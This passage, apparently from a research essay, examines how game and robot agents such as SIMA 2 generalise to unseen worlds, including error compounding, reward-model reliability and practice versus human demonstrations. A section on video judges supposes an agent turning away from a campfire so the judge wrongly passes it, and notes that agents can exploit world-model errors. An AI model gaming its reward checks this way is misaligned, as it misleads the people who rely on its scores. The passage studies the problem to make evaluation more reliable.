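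The same key can also do different things in different games. "Up" moves the character in one game and tilts the camera in another, so a model trained on raw key presses gets contradictory examples. Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues replaced the keys with 256 learned codes that group actions by their visible effects, and used a lookup table to turn each code into the buttons of a particular game. They tested the codes by having a model predict what would happen next in ten held-out games. The model's average squared error was lower with the codes than with raw keys (0.0403 compared with 0.0430), but its average absolute error was higher (0.1212 compared with 0.1153). The codes may reduce large errors, but these figures hardly show that they solve the problem of unfamiliar controls.

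Agents trained on more games survived longer, explored more and made more progress towards the goals of held-out games, though the gains shrank as the number of training games rose. The team trained versions of the agent on between tens and several hundred games, keeping the mix of physics, rules and visual styles about the same, and tested each version without further training. There were 50 held-out games according to the main paper, but the supplement also gives the number as 20.

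This is good evidence for training on a variety of games, and it supports the hope that a new game's physics will look familiar to an agent that has met enough different kinds. It is weaker evidence for collecting more demonstrations, because the agent also learned by reinforcement learning in the added games. It does not show how many games would be enough for ASKA, where a mechanic may involve a menu, a tool and a building rather than the arc of a jump.

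### Falling back on a familiar action

An agent that doesn't know what to do in a new situation still has to act, and it tends to do what it has practised most. For example, a robot that has mostly practised picking things up will try to pick up nearly anything.

In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared their robot model DreamZero with vision-language-action models, the type SIMA 2 belongs to. They count a task as new if it needs a new motion, so for a robot that has folded red shirts, folding a black shirt is familiar but folding socks is new. This is much the same distinction as the one between a known object with a new look and an unknown action. They say today's vision-language-action models can move a drink can to a picture of Taylor Swift, because they can recognise her and have been trained to move things. But the models can't untie a shoelace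 unless someone has shown them how, however much they have learned about shoelaces.

The team gave a two-armed robot ten tasks that were absent from its 500 hours of training data, including ironing, painting and untying laces. Each model made 80 attempts and received partial credit for partial progress. Models of the standard type that had also trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots averaged 16.3%. They earned some of their partial credit because they often reached for the object and tried to grasp it whatever the instruction was, and gripping a shoe happens to be a first step towards untying it.

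DreamZero averaged 39.5%. It is built on a model that generates video, and it predicts a short video of the task along with the movements that would produce it. Its scores varied widely, and even its better tasks ranged from 59.2% for shaking hands to 85.7% for taking a hat off a mannequin. It usually failed because the predicted video was wrong and the robot accurately carried out what it showed.

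This suggests that knowledge of how things move can replace some practice. But DreamZero scored 62.2% on familiar tasks in new places with new objects, where the best standard model scored 27.4%. Moving to new motions therefore lowered DreamZero's score by over a third and the standard models' scores by about 40%. The two sets of tasks may not be equally hard, so the comparison is rough, but DreamZero seems better overall rather than especially good at handling novelty. On a second robot, it fully completed only 22.5% of its unfamiliar tasks.

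After the team added 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the new tasks, DreamZero's average on those nine rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. The tasks were then no longer unseen, but the video included no record of robot movements, so the robot had to work out how to reproduce what it saw. This is encouraging for the idea that agents could learn a new game from videos of people playing it instead of from their own practice, since such videos are easy to find.

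A robot can also rely on the wrong part of the picture. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, cite studies in which robot models produced similar movements even when the researchers hid the camera image completely. To measure such habits, they blur random parts of the image and record how far the model's chosen action shifts. Parts that change the action a lot matter to the model. They then calculate:

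nuisance ratio = influential parts in the irrelevant background ÷ all influential parts

If 30 of the 100 most influential patches lie on the wall behind the table, the ratio is 0.3. Models with higher ratios generalised worse, and failed attempts at stacking cups depended more on background, texture and shadows than successful ones did. An agent trained on ten games could pick up similar habits, such as associating an action with one game's lighting or menu colours. That might explain why SIMA 1 failed to recognise a campfire in ASKA, though nobody appears to have run this test on it.

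### Why a good player has to test its guesses

The failures so far could be faults in particular agents, but *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives a theoretical reason to expect trouble from any agent that acts on its best guess in a new game.

The evidence an agent gets from training on ten games is compatible with many different ideas of how an eleventh works, and the picture on the screen may not show which one is correct. Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues describe games this way, giving each one hidden values φ, such as its gravity or friction, which affect what an action does but don't appear in the image.

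Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an "epistemic POMDP". A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of acting without seeing everything that matters. "Epistemic" means that the missing information is the agent's own knowledge of the rules. Even if the game hides nothing, the agent is in the position of a card player who can't see the other hands. The best policy π is the one with the highest average reward over all the worlds *w* that the agent might be in:

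average reward = Σ P(*w*) × reward of π in world *w*

Here P(*w*) is the probability of each world, given what the agent has learned from training.

Suppose that in 70% of such worlds the player has to tap a button to put out a fire, and in 30% the player has to hold it. An agent that always taps will fail in 30% of worlds, however long it keeps trying. An agent that taps first, then holds the button if the fire is still burning, succeeds in all of them. Its advantage comes entirely from changing its action after a failure.

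This requires memory. NitroGen acts on a single frame, and a fire that is still burning after a tap may look exactly as it did before. An agent that can't remember the tap will do better if it chooses at random. If it taps with probability 0.7 and holds with probability 0.3, its chance of success within two tries is:

0.7 × (1 − 0.3²) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 79%

This is better than the 70% it would get by always tapping, and no other mixture does better over two tries. But it is well below the 100% the agent could reach if it remembered its first failure. Ghosh and colleagues likewise point out that the best policy without memory may have to be random, even when every world has a single correct action.

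Ordinary training gives an agent little reason to learn this kind of testing. In each training game, a button does the same thing every time and the agent can recognise the game from its graphics, so pressing other buttons to see what happens only wastes time. The recordings don't help much either, because Bolton and colleagues gave their players guided tutorials on each game's controls and mechanics before recording them, and players who already know which key puts out the fire won't demonstrate how to find out. SIMA 2's "bridge" data did include examples of correcting an error.

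The argument for testing holds only when mistakes do little harm. If a wrong tap uses up the only bucket of water, the agent gets one try, and tapping is the best it can do. More importantly, the argument is a reason for an agent to experiment in an unseen world, not a reason to retrain it afterwards. It is enough for the agent to experiment and remember the result during play. General models have become very good at this in ARC-AGI-3's much simpler puzzle games.

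Human recordings could also supply the missing behaviour if the team recorded people in the first minutes of games they had never played. The theory doesn't establish why SIMA 2 in particular failed. The developers observed that agents often explored badly, which fits the theory, but testing buttons won't fix an agent's failure to recognise a rain collector.

### How small errors build up

A second theoretical reason is that errors can compound over a long task, as *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows. An agent trained by behaviour cloning learns from situations that good players got into. When it makes an error, it may land in a situation they avoided, such as facing a wall at close range. It has few examples of what to do there, so it is more likely to make another error.

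Even without that second effect, errors accumulate quickly. If an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step, the chance of a perfect run of *T* steps is 0.99 to the power *T*:

- 100 steps: 37%
- 300 steps: 5%

Lumine observes the screen five times per second, so 100 steps take 20 seconds and 300 take a minute. A new game raises the error rate. If unfamiliar objects push it from 1% to 3% per step, only 5% of 100-step runs are free of errors.

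Ross and Bagnell asked how much such errors can cost. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, let *J* be the total expected cost of a run, and let ε be the agent's error rate in the situations that the expert visits. Then:

*J*(agent) ≤ *J*(expert) + *T*²ε

The *T* is squared because a longer run gives the agent more chances to make an error and leaves more steps after it for the agent to be off course. An agent that errs once in 1,000 steps and never recovers spends an average of about 5 steps off course in a run of 100 and about 19 in a run of 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the steps off course. If it recovered at once from every error, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

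Some behaviour in the *IPR-1* case studies fits this account. A vision-language model trained by behaviour cloning reproduced difficult moves faithfully, but in unfamiliar situations it often stopped moving or repeated a single action. Learning by imitation can't be the whole explanation, though, because an agent trained by reinforcement learning also got stuck, failing repeatedly at the same point in a game once it had nearly stopped exploring.

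The formula gives an upper limit on the damage, and errors in real games often do far less. For example, a character who walks slightly too far left can step back. Lumine 2's run through Cyberpunk 2077 lasted 23.7 hours, or over 400,000 decisions at five per second. Even an error rate of one in 10,000 would have produced more than 40 errors, so the agent must have recovered from many of them. The formula also describes agents trained purely by imitation, whereas SIMA 2 was then trained by reinforcement learning in its training games, where it experienced the consequences of its own errors.

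The problem affects any long task, even in games the agent knows well, so it can't by itself explain why a short walk to a rain collector fails. It also doesn't show that agents have to learn without people. Ross and Bagnell's remedy is to have the expert demonstrate what to do in the situations the learner gets into. For a game-playing agent, that would mean letting it play the new game until it goes wrong and then recording how a person recovers.

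## What practice in the new world achieved

Ross and Bagnell's remedy brings a person back whenever the agent goes wrong. Bolton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to improve SIMA 2 without that help. They let it keep trying tasks in a new world, trained it on the scored attempts and measured the change. They did this in ASKA with tasks written by people, in ASKA again with tasks chosen by Gemini, and in city scenes generated by Genie 3. The agent improved in all three experiments, but the size of the improvement is less certain in two of them because the reward model used in training also scored the final test.

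### A fixed list of tasks in ASKA

The list included gathering ("Gather the berries"), using objects ("Go to sleep in the shelter"), walking somewhere ("Go near the raw food silo") and finding a menu ("View the tasks of the farm crop"). The team used the same list in every round, so a rising score had to come from the agent and not from easier tasks. They also recorded people with at least several hours' experience of ASKA doing these tasks, and scored the recordings with the same reward model.

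At first, SIMA 2 reached the success threshold of 50 on less than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on all of them. Its average score also passed the players' average, though it beat them on only some of the tasks. It could now walk to the rain collector and the workshop hut, and put out a campfire.

An agent can score above 50 on a task without always completing it. If six attempts in ten succeed with a score of 80 and the other four fail with a score of 10, the average is 52. Bolton and colleagues report a score for each task but not the share of attempts that succeeded.

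The comparison with experienced players probably makes the agent look better than it should. The reward model gives lower scores for unnecessary actions, and repeated rounds of practice trained the agent to score well with this model, while the players were just playing ASKA. A player who looks around before walking to the silo loses marks, though few people would call that a mistake. The penalty also affects the agent's starting point, since some of SIMA 2's early scores below 50 may have been for tasks it completed clumsily.

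Bolton and colleagues measured SIMA 2's zero-shot play in ASKA with an automatic test, but they report results on it only from before practice. If the success rate on that test had also risen after practice, biases in the reward model's scoring could not explain the improvement.

The team also tested the agent on the same tasks it had practised. That was reasonable for an experiment meant to show whether repeated practice improves performance on a given task. But a person playing ASKA with the agent will ask for other things too, and the team held back no ASKA tasks to measure how well the agent does on ones it hasn't practised.

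### A shelter within an hour

In the second experiment, the task setter chose what the agent practised, focusing on skills that help a player progress and skills the agent was bad at. With extra crafting practice, the agent eventually learned to use ASKA's crafting menu.

To test the result, a person guided the agent through ASKA's technology tree, the sequence of items and buildings that a player unlocks. The agent built a shelter within an hour. It got much further than SIMA 1 or SIMA 2 without the practice.

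This is the best evidence that practice worked, because it doesn't depend on the reward model's scores. Anyone can check whether the agent built a shelter, and an agent that had only learned to get high scores would have got stuck at an early step. Using the crafting menu also matters more than building a campfire, because it takes several unfamiliar steps in a row, the kind of mechanic SIMA 2 handled worst when it first entered the world.

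However, a person gave the agent instructions, so the test shows that it could carry out the steps but provides little evidence about whether it could have worked out which step came next. Bolton and colleagues don't say how detailed the instructions were, how many runs they made or how many ended with a shelter. They also chart the shortest route from a new game to summoning the first villager, a core mechanic of this village-building game. They name the shelter as the furthest point the agent reached, so it apparently didn't summon a villager.

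Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2*, describes this kind of improvement as independent of human demonstrations and intervention. That is accurate about demonstrations, but people still wrote the rubric, told the task setter which skills to favour and guided the final test.

### From city streets to red mushrooms

In the third experiment, SIMA 2 practised in Genie 3 worlds with city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. The team kept natural landscapes for testing, with tasks such as walking to a red mushroom. The agent's scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the landscape tasks.

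This is the only one of the three experiments that tested the agent on tasks it hadn't practised, so it is the only one with evidence that practice in one place helps in another. Developers would need practice to carry over like this if they wanted an agent to become more general and not just better at ASKA.

The transfer was between fairly similar tasks, though. A forest looks nothing like a high street, but in both the agent mostly has to find an object, walk up to it and stop. SIMA 2 could often do this before it practised. Practice may have made it better at searching or at recognising objects. It may also have taught it habits that the rubric rewards in any world, such as walking straight to the target and then standing still. The reward model also scored the natural scenes, so the scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

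The team had used human raters in several of the training games. If raters had also watched attempts from before and after practice, without knowing which were which, the results of the first and third experiments would be much easier to interpret.

### How often video judges are wrong

A reward model can pass a failed attempt, which teaches the agent to repeat the wrong behaviour, or fail a successful one, which weakens the signal from what the agent did right. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of both mistakes from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for reasoning about robots. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that had failed to pull out a drawer, and to another that was still holding a toy monkey above a towel when its attempt ended. The model also gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that did open the drawer.

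Bolton and colleagues tuned their reward model's prompt to human preferences, but they don't report how often the model agreed with people afterwards. Several 2026 studies suggest what to expect from models that judge attempts on video.

- *OSCAR* (2026) had GPT-5 judge 100 videos of robots that people had already labelled. The model agreed with the human label on 78. It passed only 10% of the failures, but it also rejected about a third of the successes.
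- *SWE-Game* (2026) tested whether a model could tell from video if the parts of a computer-made game worked. The model caught 75% of the defects, so it let a quarter through. Programs that ran the game and checked it directly caught 94%.
- *PlaySuite* (2026) compared four models with six people, who rated a player's progress in 60 gameplay videos on a five-level scale. The two best models came within one level of a person's rating about 91% of the time, nearly as often as two people did with each other (93%). The other two managed 77% and 81%.

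The *PlaySuite* raters didn't agree closely among themselves either. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A rubric fitted to human preferences will also be uncertain in cases where people are uncertain.

Judging success is harder in a new setting. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a model to decide whether a robot had completed its task. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of successes it passed and the share of failures it rejected) was 95.2% on a robot it knew from training, and 92.5% on two tasks it had never seen that robot do. On 459 attempts from laboratories and robots outside its training, it fell to 78.2%. The model's confidence also became less reliable, with the average gap between the probability it gave and how often it was right growing from about 3 percentage points to 15.

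If this carries over to games, a reward model should work much better on a new instruction in a familiar game than on a game it hardly knows. ASKA is closer to an unfamiliar game, as the team chose it partly because Gemini had probably seen little of it. The drop may be smaller for Gemini, which is a far more general model than Chen's. But the general model that Chen's started from scored only 79.4% on the same unfamiliar attempts.

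Some mistakes come from what the video shows. *WindowsWorld* (2026) examined a model that judged agents working in ordinary computer programs. The model agreed closely with people overall, but it wrongly passed some attempts when one window covered the real state of another, and wrongly failed some when the goal appeared only briefly before the agent switched away. ASKA's menu tasks are prone to the second mistake. Chen's model looks at ten evenly spaced frames, or about one every seven seconds in a one-minute attempt, so it could easily miss a menu that is open for two seconds. Bolton and colleagues don't say how many frames their reward model received.

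Sometimes the video doesn't contain the answer. Chen collected 200 robot videos from the public, and the person labelling them found 65 too ambiguous to judge.

### Why rare successes are the hardest to learn from

How much harm such mistakes do depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a judge passes 90% of real successes and 10% of failures, and the agent makes 1,000 attempts. If the agent succeeds 20% of the time, the judge passes 180 of the 200 successes and 80 of the 800 failures, so 69% of the attempts it passes are real successes. If the agent succeeds only 5% of the time, the same judge passes 45 of the 50 successes and 95 of the 950 failures, so only 32% are real successes.

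In general, if the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and the judge passes a share *a* of the successes and a share *b* of the failures, then:

share of passed attempts that are genuine = *ap* ÷ (*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*))

The table applies this to the imagined judge and to the error rates measured in two of the studies. The figures reported for *SWE-Game* imply that the model passed about 81% of the working parts.

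| Agent's real success rate | Judge passes 90% of successes, 10% of failures | 66% and 10% (GPT-5 in *OSCAR*) | 81% and 25% (video model in *SWE-Game*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 87% | 77% |
| 20% | 69% | 62% | 45% |
| 5% | 32% | 26% | 15% |
| 1% | 8% | 6% | 3% |

Practice is therefore least reliable where the agent's zero-shot skill is lowest. This is a problem for the SIMA 2 argument for practice, which is mainly about new objects and mechanics, the things an agent does worst at first.

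An agent that succeeds 5% of the time can still learn from recordings of which only 32% are genuine successes. If the next version copied those recordings exactly, it would succeed 32% of the time. A second round would raise that to 81% and a third to 97%, because each round filters out more of the failures despite the judge's mistakes.

But this works only if the judge's mistakes are spread randomly across all failures. Suppose instead that the agent puts out the campfire in 5% of its attempts, and in another 10% turns away until the fire is off the screen. The judge can't tell these apart and passes 90% of both, while rejecting every other failure. It still passes only about 10% of failures overall, like the judge in the first example, but two thirds of the attempts it passes are failures. Further rounds don't help because the judge treats both kinds alike, so the agent gets stuck at a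 real success rate of 33% while the judge passes 90% of its attempts.

The judge's scores alone would show steady improvement in both cases, which is the main reason to be cautious about the rising scores on the fixed ASKA list and in the Genie 3 worlds. This ambiguity doesn't mean that SIMA 2 learned to fool its reward model. Bolton and colleagues show the agent putting out a campfire after practice, and the shelter is hard to explain unless the agent had learned many real skills. The examples also simplify the training, since SIMA 2's reward model gives scores from 0 to 100 and the team hasn't published how it used those scores.

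### Making the scores more reliable

The most direct remedy is to check some tasks with a program. The results in *SWE-Game* strongly support this, and the SIMA 2 team already had such programs for ASKA. People have to write them for each new game, which is labour the practice loop is meant to avoid. But a few dozen would be enough to show how often the reward model is wrong in that game, and on which kinds of task.

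A stricter pass mark also helps. *VLAW* (2026), a study on robots, found that a model asked for a plain yes or no passed too many failed attempts. The study then counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and wrong passes fell substantially on 40 hand-labelled attempts. Suppose a stricter mark lowers the pass rates of the first imagined judge from 90% of successes and 10% of failures to 70% and 2%. For an agent that succeeds 5% of the time, 1,000 attempts then yield 35 genuine passes and 19 false ones, so 65% are genuine instead of 32%. However, the stricter mark loses ten of the 45 successes that the judge passed before, when there were few to begin with. The right mark is also hard to choose in advance for a new game, because Chen's results suggest that a model's probabilities are less reliable in an unfamiliar setting.

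Raising the pass mark won't catch mistakes that the judge makes with confidence, but developers can show the judge what failure looks like. *Position* (2026) argues that good reward models need data on bad behaviour, and its prompt has room for descriptions of typical failures and frames from failed attempts. In the campfire example, it could be enough to tell the judge that a fire outside the picture may still be burning. Someone has to spot the trick first, though, so people would still need to watch some of the passed attempts.

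Developers could also add a second judge at little cost. Chen's model judges an attempt in about a quarter of a second on one graphics processor, which comes to roughly 19 cents per 1,000 verdicts, not counting video processing. A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Chen's model learned partly from labels written by OpenAI and Anthropic models, so it may make some of the same mistakes they do.

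The task setter can also help by raising the agent's success rate. If the agent almost never crafts an axe, the task setter can first ask it to open the crafting menu. With the same judge, raising the success rate from 5% to 20% lifts the share of judged successes that are genuine from 32% to 69%. The SIMA 2 loop already does some of this, since its task setter is prompted to choose tasks that the agent can probably achieve. This may be one reason why practice worked as well as it did.

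### What the agent may have lost

Training a model on something new can make it worse at what it could already do, which is called catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. Bolton and colleagues measured a milder form in SIMA 2, whose scores on three standard tests fell after its main training. The table gives the loss at each stage as a percentage of the original Gemini model's score, so a 15.4% loss would lower a score of 60% to about 51%.

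| Test | After supervised training on gameplay and other data | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

SIMA 2's scores fell even though the team had mixed Gemini's ordinary training data into the gameplay data to prevent this. In the second stage of training, the agent recovered some of its mathematics score, while its loss in coding doubled. Some of this may be chance, since a single AIME exam has only 15 questions, but the changes would have been hard to predict without testing.

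Practice in ASKA was another round of training, on a single game. Bolton and colleagues don't report the agent's skill in the older games afterwards, or any further results on the three tests. They also don't say whether they kept mixing in other material during practice. So we know that the agent became better at ASKA but not whether it became worse at anything else. Valheim is an obvious game to check, because it is also a Norse survival game with campfires and crafting menus. After many rounds of learning ASKA's menu, the agent could start treating Valheim's as if it worked the same way. The team already had automatic tests in all ten training worlds, so it could have checked for such losses without recording anyone new.

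This gap matters when choosing between practice and adaptation during play. If an agent loses old skills when it learns a lasting new one, an agent that keeps its weights fixed and writes notes may do better, at least when it has to play many games.

One way to limit forgetting is to penalize a model more the further its answers move from those of the original model. Chen did this on part of the training data for the judge in *RoboJev*. In unfamiliar laboratories, the judge trained with the penalty ranked a random success above a random failure 89% of the time, compared with 85% for one trained without it. This is modest evidence, because Chen trained each version only once and tested a judge, not an agent that plays. Developers could also mix recordings from the old games into the practice data, or save a separate copy of the agent for each new world and load the ASKA copy only for ASKA.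 Separate copies would protect the old skills completely, but would give up the aim of one agent that gets better everywhere.

### Genie 4 and the supply of practice worlds

If practice in generated worlds carries over to new ones, the supply of such worlds matters. For the 2025 experiments, the SIMA 2 team got access to Genie 3 from colleagues at Google DeepMind. Genie 4, announced in October 2026, went first to trusted testers. Google then opened it to eligible subscribers of its AI Ultra plan on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026) and to developers a day later (Google, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026). An outside laboratory can now generate interactive worlds from its own software and put its own agent in them.

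Users can also change a Genie 4 world while it is running, by typing that it should rain or that a new character should appear. Genie 3 had a version of this, which the abstract for NeurIPS's *Genie 3* keynote calls "promptable world events". In Genie 4, Gemini models also interpret the prompts and plan the events. A task setter could use this to make practice harder as the agent improves, for instance by hiding the red mushroom behind a fallen tree. Nobody seems to have reported such an experiment. Google DeepMind's Genie 4 page lists worlds where agents like SIMA learn new skills as a future application, though the company has begun to try Genie 4 with robots.

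For now, Genie 4 allows around a minute of continuous interaction, according to Google DeepMind. Genie 3 now allows three-minute sessions and can chain worlds together, according to AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026), so the newer model is more realistic but gives an agent less time. A minute is long enough to find a mushroom but not to build anything like the shelter in ASKA, which took the agent up to an hour.

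Other limits make game mechanics in particular harder to learn. Genie 4 often produces legible text only if the description of the world includes it, so it is a poor place to practise reading menus or on-screen prompts. Objects can also change or drift as a session goes on, especially after several edits or when the agent moves around. This makes it hard for an agent to learn, for example, that a certain key puts out a fire, because the fire may look different or be gone when the agent turns back.

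Judging whether an agent has succeeded is also harder in generated worlds. In ASKA, rules written by the game's designers determine whether a fire is out, and the screen often shows the result. A world made of generated video has no such record, so a reward model has to judge from the picture alone. Genie 4 is built partly on Gemini models, so if Gemini models an object's behavior incorrectly, the generated world may reproduce the error and a Gemini reward model may accept it.

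Practice in more worlds should help most with the skills that improved in the Genie 3 experiment, such as finding things and walking to them in all kinds of places. Agents can't learn the rules of a particular commercial game this way, such as which key puts out a fire in ASKA.

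## Practice against demonstrations in direct comparisons

SIMA 2 got better at ASKA by practising there, but its developers didn't train a second copy of the agent on more recordings of people playing the game, so we can't tell whether practice was the better use of effort. A fair test would start from one trained agent, give demonstrations to one copy and practice to another for the same effort, and compare them on the same tasks. Nobody seems to have published such a test in an unseen 3D game. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026), a benchmark for self-improvement in unfamiliar Game Boy games, gives agents no demonstrations, so it doesn't make this comparison either. Several experiments in Minecraft and with robots come close, but their results conflict.

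### Imitation first, then reinforcement learning

OpenAI's Minecraft agent VPT showed early on that practice depends heavily on what an agent has already learned. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, recorded the key presses of paid players and used 1,962 hours of this play to train a model that infers the keys from the video. They used that model to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web, then trained an agent to imitate the play in it.

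The agent could chop down trees, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the paid players made 5.44. Further training on web videos of people starting new worlds led to 2.5 times as many crafting tables but no new skills. Further training on recordings of paid players building a simple house led to 213 times as many, and the agent made wooden and stone tools for the first time.

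Next came reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The team compared three starting agents.

| Starting agent | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| No training at all | Never learned to collect logs reliably |
| Imitation of web videos | Mined iron ore and built furnaces, but couldn't smelt iron |
| The same, plus videos of new worlds | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

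People given the same goal and 20 minutes, rather than the agent's ten, got these last three items in 57%, 15% and 12% of games. With practice, the agent got two of the three more often than people did, but only if it had first trained on the extra videos. In early experiments, the house recordings improved the agent far more than the videos of new worlds did before practice, but the videos were also better preparation for practice.

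Practice could also make the agent lose skills it already had. When the team removed a penalty for deviating from the imitation model, the agent got stuck on the first few items.

The experiment doesn't show that practice helped more than a comparable amount of additional human play would have, because the team didn't test that. The agent practiced for about 1.3 million ten-minute games, or roughly 200,000 hours.

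An agent can also practise without playing the real game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which trained only on 2,541 hours of the Minecraft recordings that OpenAI had paid for. It first learned to predict what the game would show after each key press, then learned to imitate the players. After that it practised inside its own predictions, using a reward model also learned from the recordings, and it entered the real game only to be tested.

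In 1,000 test games of an hour each, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found diamonds in 0.7%. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3 model, which only imitated the same players, made the pickaxe in 11%. Dreamer 4 had other advantages over that agent, so the better comparison is with Dreamer 4 before it practised. Practice helped it succeed more often and faster, especially with the hardest items, and required no new recordings.

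This is good evidence that imitation alone doesn't use everything a set of recordings offers. But the practice world is made from recordings of the game, so the method wouldn't help an agent that enters ASKA without any. Most of the recordings could be ordinary video without key presses, though. With key presses for only 100 of its 2,500 hours, the model predicted the effects of actions over 80% as well as it did with key presses for all of them. The predicted game's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and objects in the inventory sometimes change by mistake. Luo and colleagues warn that an agent can learn to exploit such errors.

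### Replacing recorded key presses

Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct comparison in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*. In their Minecraft agent, a planner trained on video of people playing generates a short clip of what a good player would do next. A second model then picks the keys that should make the game look like the clip.

This second model can learn from recorded key presses or from its own play. When learning from its own play, it starts by pressing almost random keys and trains on what each one does. It gets stuck whenever it hasn't learned the right key, so the team adds random variation to its actions until one of them works. Even a failed attempt is a correct example of what those keys do, so the method needs no reward model and avoids training on misjudged attempts, which SIMA 2 can do.

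The team kept the design of the planner and tried both ways of learning the keys.

| Minecraft test | Keys learned from about 3,000 hours of human play | Keys learned from the agent's own play |
|---|---|---|
| Find a cave | 91% | 82%, after 5 hours |
| Make a waterfall and photograph it | 45% | 36%, after 5 hours |
| Ten simple instructions | 71% | 64% |
| Get a diamond within an hour | 5.5% | None, after 140 hours |

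Human recordings did better than practice in every comparison, but not by much on the shorter tasks. The figures for the cave and the waterfall fit counts out of 11, so each gap would be a single attempt. Only the diamond task shows a clear advantage for the recordings. Practice did very well considering that the agent's own play was so much shorter than the human recordings. Ryu and colleagues explain that a clumsy agent gets into situations that human players rarely visit, much as Ross and Bagnell's analysis predicts.

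However, practice replaced only the recorded key presses. The planner still learned what to do from 2,946 hours of people playing Minecraft. In a new game, the planner would need information about what a good player does there, which SIMA 2 lacked in ASKA's crafting menu.

### Demonstrations and practice together

Practice and demonstrations may each be weak without the other. In *Player-1*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on only 16.4 hours of demonstrations from 172 games. The model then practised in 16 small, purpose-built games that involve aiming, fighting, driving, navigating or using menus. Programs inside these games award the points. The team tested three versions on 100 Minecraft tasks.

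| Training | Success in Minecraft |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 17.7% |
| Practice only | 16.7% |
| Demonstrations, then practice | 51.7% |

Each method achieved little on its own, so it makes little sense to attribute the 51.7% to one or the other. The practice was also short, at 25,600 attempts of at most ten seconds each, or no more than about 71 hours of play. But the team didn't test an agent with another 71 hours of demonstrations, so we don't know how much of the gain the extra demonstrations could have produced.

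The agent didn't practise in Minecraft, but the game wasn't fully held out, because some of the demonstrations came from OpenAI's Minecraft recordings. On a larger set of 300 tasks, practice raised success in combat from 12.5% to 52.3%, but in harvesting only from 6.6% to 10.4%. Five of the 16 practice games are about combat, while none closely resembles gathering materials in Minecraft. Practice in other games, like demonstrations from them, therefore seems to help mainly with tasks that resemble those games.

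### Robots, and two opposite results

The most direct comparisons come from robotics. *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* compares practice with additional demonstrations, starting from the same agent, on a task where a robot arm pushes blocks around a table. In simulation, an agent trained on a tenth of a large set of human demonstrations succeeded 45% of the time. Eight times as many demonstrations raised this to 60%, while practice that lasted only a tenth as long as the original demonstrations raised it to 75%.

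On real robots, more demonstrations barely helped. Agents trained on 20% and on 80% of the data both succeeded about 62–63% of the time, and practice amounting to about 3% more attempts raised both to 87–88%. Practice had a smaller but still large advantage on a harder simulated task, fitting a peg into a socket. Training on 5,000 demonstrations and 2,500 practice attempts worked better than training on 10,000 demonstrations and roughly as well as training on 15,000, so each practice attempt was worth about four extra demonstrations.

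The team also replaced the blocks with a banana, which the robot had never pushed. The banana rotates if the robot pushes it in the wrong place. About eight hours of practice on two robots raised the success rate from 63% to 85%. This is the closest case to meeting a new object in a game, but there is no matching test with added demonstrations.

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, combines demonstrations with practice in its model π∗0.6 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). The robot first learns from demonstrations, then tries the task while a person sometimes takes over to correct it. People mark each attempt as a success or failure, and a second model learns from these marks to estimate how far the robot is from finishing, and so whether an action helped more than expected. Each action is labelled "positive" or "negative" on this basis. The robot trains on all of them, including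 those from bad attempts, which teach it which actions count as negative. When the robot is later put to work, it receives the positive label and so produces the better kind of action.

The robot practised folding T-shirts and shorts in two rounds of 300 attempts, without corrections. Its success rate rose above 90% after the first round, and by the end it folded about 50% more items per hour. It also more than doubled its speed at making espresso and folding more varied laundry. Box assembly slowed after the first round but improved greatly in the second, so one round can give the wrong impression. Amin and colleagues don't report what the same effort spent on demonstrations would have achieved. They argue that human corrections mainly fix large mistakes and do little for subtler qualities such as speed.

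In a November 2026 experiment, by contrast, demonstrations helped more than practice. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, trained a simulated robot arm to move a chess king between two named squares. An agent trained on 1,000 demonstrations succeeded 32% of the time, and one trained on 10,000 succeeded 60% of the time. The researchers added 1,000 of the first agent's own attempts and tried several methods of learning from them, including a version of the π∗0.6 method, but none gave a measurable improvement. Adding 10,000 attempts to the second agent's training didn't help either. Corrections from an automatic coach made no consistent difference.

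They left out two parts of the original π∗0.6 recipe, the human corrections and an earlier stage of training with the same labels, and trained each agent only once. Their simplest method, copying the agent's successful attempts, also had little chance of showing a gain in the smaller test. The results for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 demonstrations (10%, 32% and 60%) suggest that success rises fairly steadily with each tenfold increase. Between the last two, we can estimate the success rate for *n* demonstrations as:

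success ≈ 32% + 28 points × log₁₀(*n* / 1,000)

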